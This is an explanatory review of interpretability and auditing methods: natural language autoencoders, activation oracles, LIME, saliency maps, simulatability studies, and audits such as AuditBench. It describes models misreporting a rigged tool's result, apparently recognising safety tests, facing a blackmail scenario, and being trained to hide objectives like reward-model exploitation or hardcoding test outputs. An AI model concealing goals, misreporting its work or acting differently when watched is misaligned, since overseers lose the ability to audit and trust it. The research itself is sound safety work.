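The loss would be just as low if the two models developed a code that no person could read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from its warm-started version, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its next-word probabilities have moved. To look for a hidden code, they reworded the finished texts, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

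### Changing a planned rhyme

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had picked its rhyme in advance.

To test this, they edited the text. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original). They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

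h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other attempts were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, but it is weaker than the result for Dallas and Sacramento. The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the edit might only have made those words more likely, without altering a plan.

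Another experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, without supplying the new answer, and steered the model with the resulting difference in activation. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, while a random change in activation had less effect. The behaviour itself was fragile, however, and did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

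### The tool that returned 492

During safety checks on Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its answer was correct, but a reader would wrongly assume it came from the tool.

The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that figure. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for a number ending in 92 that came from the tool's result.

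The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether "deception" was the right word for what happened at that token.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the model had trained on prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The verbaliser had the advantage of not needing a question, since it is hard to see what anyone would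 have asked an oracle to get the same clue.

### Invented details

The text about the rhyme also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses the phrase as an example of confabulation and recommends reading the texts for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

That advice comes from a check in which Claude Haiku 4.5 compared claims in the verbaliser's texts with the passages the target model had been processing. Claims about the theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually still close to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring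 tokens.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This is surprising, because deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The difference was noisy, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse pattern in three open models, where an index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose with the FVE (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). They also found that between 76% and 93% of the claims from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a verbaliser variously gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and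 Tracy Ellzell.

Even so, another language model given only a text from one of the released autoencoders could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A text can evidently contain many false or unsupported claims and still have enough information to identify the passage it came from.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this is exactly what the training rewards. A successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description states that the activation responds to words like "sorry", and the second that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part or replacing it with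 a false account of the model's purpose would not affect the score, as long as the new wording didn't change the rebuilt activation.

The experiment in which researchers deleted claims does not answer this objection, because they deleted only claims about the source passage and none about what the model was doing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides evidence that the score is insensitive even to ordinary details. Dingeto took texts from the autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original texts scored 0.84. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes affected the score noticeably. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the score also stayed high after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly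 on the gist.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes, for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false words from the verbaliser. Between 53% and 89% of the false words mattered to the reconstruction. With an independent reconstructor, the share fell to between 8% and 23%. Rewording a text or translating it into French might not reveal such a code, because the new text would still contain the false fact.

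The steering experiments are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld, since editing a statement about the model's plan changed what the model wrote. They answer that "mouse" only pointed the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The model's behaviour then showed what this region does, and the reconstruction score contributed nothing to that finding. They also think the activation added in the even-number experiment may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers incur a penalty. That would show that the activation influences the choice of number, but not that it is a "belief" about rewards.

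A false description would have scored just as well if it had led to the same reconstruction. But the reconstructor also makes a description unusually easy to test, because anyone can edit a sentence in it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The sentence about the rabbit passed that test about half the time, which is evidence for that sentence but not for the many untested ones.

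Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely editing claims about an activation's role to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reader should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also print these claims separately from those that only identify the activation.

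### Whether a model suspects a test

The objection matters most when a description concerns something nobody can observe. A safety test is less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, and its output may not reveal that recognition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own output never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic was 4%.

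The measure responded as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. But the measure can miss clear cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, while the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

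Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. But an activation that represented an artificial-sounding prompt or the usual benchmark format would respond to all these changes in the same way. Anthropic advises treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works for rhymes and sums but not for hidden beliefs, because there is no independent record of them.

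The editing test would help here too. Researchers could change "this is a test" to "this is real" in a description, steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves worse. The result would not settle whether the activation is a belief, but for safety it matters more whether the activation changes the model's behaviour.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a text correctly narrows it down to the first two. The best single guess is the average of the possibilities, which is (0, 0) both with and without the text, so the text receives no extra reward for its information.

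The Flow-NLA method adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text. A text that rules out some of the possibilities now makes the task easier, so it earns more reward. The table gives the share of claims that the source contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
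| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The improvement left the texts about as informative as before. But most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, doesn't require claims to have support.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first tries to rebuild the source passage from an activation without being given a question. The second answers questions using only the rebuilt passage, so a person can check where an error came from. Training favours passages that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers of the original.

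Zhao and colleagues tested their method on activations from 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes. It produced an invented patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three methods trained to answer questions directly. But it gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others. It was right about the patient's sex 70% of the time, no better than answering without any information, while the others were right at least 99% of the time. A rebuilt passage also shows only what the target model received, so it doesn't explain how the model used that information.

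Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model alongside extra linear predictors that have to read chosen facts from its activations. This pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. A separate probe can then check a verbaliser's claims. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe scored 0.96 at separating true claims from false ones, compared with 0.82 without the extra training.

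The check also worked in a test where an adversary replaced a true word in a text with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still separated true from false with a score of 0.95. On the ordinary model, its score fell to 0.51, about chance.

This protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Developers also have to build the protection in during training, so it doesn't help with a model they can't retrain. The model may not use the chosen facts, since its behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered the activations that held them.

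## What each method costs and which helps people predict or audit a model

Every method covered so far can produce a false explanation. The choice between them depends partly on the resources each one needs and partly on whether people learn anything about the model from the result.

The table compares what each method requires. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor, a type of chip that companies use to train and run models. The training figure for activation oracles comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained one for Qwen3-8B. The figure for natural language autoencoders comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and is for Gemma-3-27B, which is more than three times as large. Anyone who has a model's weights can also record and change its activations.

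| Method | Access needed | Data to collect | Training cost | Cost per explanation | Human time and expertise | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale generator | The situation and the move | Over 2,000 remarks from 60 players | One text-generating network | One run of the generator | Recruiting players; none to read the result | Remove the cause it names and rerun the agent |
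| Language model's own account | Outputs | None | None | A few sentences of output | Almost none | Change the cause it names and ask again |
| Extracted tree | Outputs | At least 1,000 labelled examples per test in the tree | Fitting the tree | Following one branch | Reading up to 15 tests | Change an attribute and compare the two models |
| LIME | Outputs | None in advance | None | 5,000 queries, taking from 3 seconds to 10 minutes | Choosing which features to vary | Change a feature it marks and rerun the model |
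| Blurring map | Raw scores for the moves | None | None | 257 runs per frame | Interpreting the map | Move or remove the marked object |
| Gradient map | Weights | None | None | One run forwards and one back | Interpreting the map | Move or remove the marked object |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Activations from a large collection of text | One network per layer | One run of the model and the autoencoder | Naming the features | Change the feature and check the effect |
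| Attribution graph | Weights | Inputs and outputs of every MLP | Replacements for all the MLPs | Building one graph | A few hours per prompt, by a specialist | Swap a feature in the original model |
| Activation oracle | Weights | About a million questions and answers | 10 GPU-hours | One short answer | Choosing questions and checking answers | Change what it names in the activations or the prompt |
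| Natural language autoencoder | Weights | Activations, and summaries for the warm start | 576 GPU-hours after the warm start | About 500 tokens per activation | Reading for themes and checking claims | Edit a claim and steer the model with the difference |

### Costs paid once and costs paid each time

The total cost of n explanations is

F + cn,

where F is the cost of setting the method up and c is the cost of each explanation. The cheapest method for one explanation may therefore be the most expensive for a thousand.

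Suppose someone wants to explain a black box's decisions and pays for each query. LIME needs no queries to set up but uses 5,000 per explanation. A tree with 15 tests needs about 15,000 queries to build if it uses 1,000 new examples for each test, and none after that. LIME is cheaper for one or two explanations, the costs are about equal for three, and the tree is cheaper for four or more. For 1,000 explanations, LIME would need five million queries. The tree may still be a poor choice if its fidelity is low.

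Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders take much more compute to set up. Training the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 GPU-hours, though on slightly newer GPUs. Each further improvement of the same size in an autoencoder also takes more compute, because the fraction of variance it explains rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles.

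A developer may not have to train a new oracle or autoencoder for each version of a model. Karvonen and colleagues used their oracles on specially trained versions of the target models without retraining the oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders also seemed to transfer well between versions, though they did not study this carefully.

A natural language autoencoder still takes a lot of compute to use after training. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to describe in full. Describing 50 chosen tokens takes about 25,000, but may miss the important one. They think sparse autoencoders or probes might use little enough compute to monitor every token a model produces during training, but that natural language autoencoders use too much.

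Human time is harder to reduce than computing costs. At three hours per prompt, 100 attribution graphs would take a specialist 300 hours. The autoencoder's texts are quicker to read but still need checking. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they are right about general topics roughly 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

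Asking people to predict what a model will do is one way to test whether they have learned anything from an explanation. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. In a forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing explanations, so the change in their accuracy measured what the explanations added. The forward test used inputs that the model got wrong half the time, so students couldn't do well just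 by giving the correct answer to the task.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the model's output rarely changes.
- A decision-boundary method, which shows small edits that lead to a different output.
- A prototype model, which compares the input with a similar example from its training.
- A composite of the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It divides the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

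| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's result on census data and the prototype model's result in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average, so two are modest evidence. LIME's true effect on census data could plausibly be from 2 to 20 points. The prototype model is itself a classifier, so its result doesn't show that prototypes can explain an existing black-box model.

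One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor's rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with other changes, so the rule no longer applied and didn't help students predict that the output would become negative.

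Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not significantly improve students' accuracy on either type of data.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people with no background in AI to predict the choices of an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points in the game, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants saw what it did after making their prediction. One group received no explanation, while the others saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

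Reward bars divide an agent's estimate of its future score into parts with a clear meaning. An ordinary agent of this type computes a single estimate, Q(s, a), for action a in state s. This agent learned a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one, and added them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c is the type of reward. The bars for an action show its separate Q_c values. If attacking a fort has an expected gain of 120 from enemy damage and an expected loss of 30 from friendly damage, its total is 90. A player can then see why the agent prefers it to an attack with a gain of 80 and no loss.

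After the game, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not, while the advantage from saliency maps was just short of significant.

The bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's play. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these estimates while still making random moves, which sometimes hit its own side, and it kept them after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. Numbers can evidently help non-experts when each has a clear meaning, even though Frogger's viewers gave the robot that displayed numbers their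 lowest ranking.

None of the explanations consistently improved predictions, and nobody's predictions improved over the course of the game. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing. At three other decision points, people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and people with neither had the highest. Some participants tried to consider everything on the screen, while those without explanations applied a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

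At every decision point, people who saw both kinds of explanation also took longer than the control group, by more than the sum of the extra time each kind added alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### More confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to a starting question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The study used 50 starting questions and seven ways of altering them.

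With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

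John-Mathews found a similar gap in the study of refused credit. One group of participants learned how much the amount or length of the loan would have to change for the bank's algorithm to accept it. They felt significantly more able to predict the algorithm's decisions in other cases than people who had received no explanation, but they scored significantly lower on questions about such cases (0.56 out of 2, compared with 0.78). Perhaps the information about two attributes drew their attention away from the others.

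Studies like these are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to make the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage of text, across 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations named the parts of the input that mattered most, which were found by removing or altering parts of it, as LIME does. The models themselves produced the others.

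| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most important words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The most important evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The model's reason, given after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

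The fluently reworded evidence was pleasant to read but much less useful than a fixed template that named the sentence.

A model's chain of thought makes its answers easier to predict, but most of that benefit may have little to do with the particular model. Llama's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. A good analysis of the passage helps someone predict any competent model's answer. The part of the gain specific to Llama is closer to the difference, about 6 points.

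Researchers also cannot substitute a language model's predictions for people's without further checks. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that language models can make their predictions without using the explanations.

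### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing a model is harder than predicting its next answer, because the auditor may not know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective.

The model's objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It had first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this, so a user might notice chocolate in a recipe without learning why the model had added it.

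The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the test, use a natural language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. The researchers had trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the documents about the invented study. To win, the auditor had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

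Anthropic reports that auditors who had no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases in reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

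This shows that a description of activations can contain a reason that an auditor would rarely find by talking to the model. The result has several limits:

- The natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so it had inherited what that model learned from the invented study. This would also be true in a real audit, but it gave the method an advantage over the sparse autoencoder.
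- The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand to check the new rules.
- The choice of layer mattered. An autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.
- The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect the habits to a cause.

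Searching the training data worked well when the auditor looked in the right place. Auditors that could search only the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, did better than those that could search all the data. The auditors with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The natural language autoencoder raised their win rate but did not help the auditors with only the first stage.

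### Auditing from outputs alone

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of tools on 56 models based on Llama-3.3-70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

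The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of raw text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages in the user's role | Outputs | 53.2% |
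| Continuing many responses from a chosen opening | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and gave the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without this help, it succeeded no more often than with conversation alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

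Tools that needed the weights did worse than these three. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that used internals, but their performance also depended on how the target had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, tools using internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

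Individual cases varied more than these averages show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the methods that used only outputs each succeeded in 15. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No tool that used internals helped the investigator find it, but when the models wrote messages in the user's role, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages led the investigator to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

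A tool could also supply the right clue without leading to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore distinguish how much evidence a tool finds from how much it helps an investigator.

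The *AuditBench* results are compatible with those from the Haiku audit. *AuditBench* measures whether an investigator can name a behaviour, and a behaviour must eventually appear in some output. In the Haiku audit, the habits were comparatively easy to find, and the hard part was identifying their common cause. *AuditBench* also did not include a natural language autoencoder. The two studies suggest looking for behaviours in a model's outputs and using its internals to find out why they occur.

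The success rates on *AuditBench* may also be higher than real audits would achieve. Having the model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time when the model had learned its behaviour from documents, probably because it reproduced something like those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

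### A player, an engineer and an auditor

A rationale generator or a language model suits a player who wants running commentary because, unlike a blurring map, it can keep up with the game. The game should present the remarks as commentary, since they may not be the agent's reasons. If the player also wants to anticipate the agent's moves, the developer should test whether the remarks help, because the player's enjoyment and confidence are poor evidence that they do.

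An engineer debugging an agent usually has the weights, can restart the game from any position and needs to explain only a few failures. Methods that need no set-up suit this work. A saliency map can suggest which object matters, and the engineer can then move or remove that object to check. Reward bars also help if the engineer can plan for them before training. Probes and studies of individual channels become worth the effort when the same failure keeps occurring and the engineer can't find its cause by changing the game. A rationale generator would be a poor choice because it has no access to the policy.

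An auditor who must rule out a hidden reason has the most difficult job, because failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the auditor starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46.

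The audit lowered the probability by only four points. Nineteen independent audits would reduce the chance of missing an objective to below 5% (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). But audits that all used the same autoencoder on the same layer would not be independent, because each would miss whatever that layer fails to reveal.

The auditor should therefore combine methods that are likely to fail in different ways: many varied prompts to find unusual behaviour, a search of the training data if the developer allows it, and descriptions of activations to suggest reasons for the behaviour. The auditor should then test any suggested reason with an intervention. To find out how often this combination misses something, the auditor also needs to train copies of the model to have known hidden objectives and audit those. *AuditBench* shows that the copies should learn their objectives in several different ways, since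 a method that works on copies trained one way may fail on copies trained another way.
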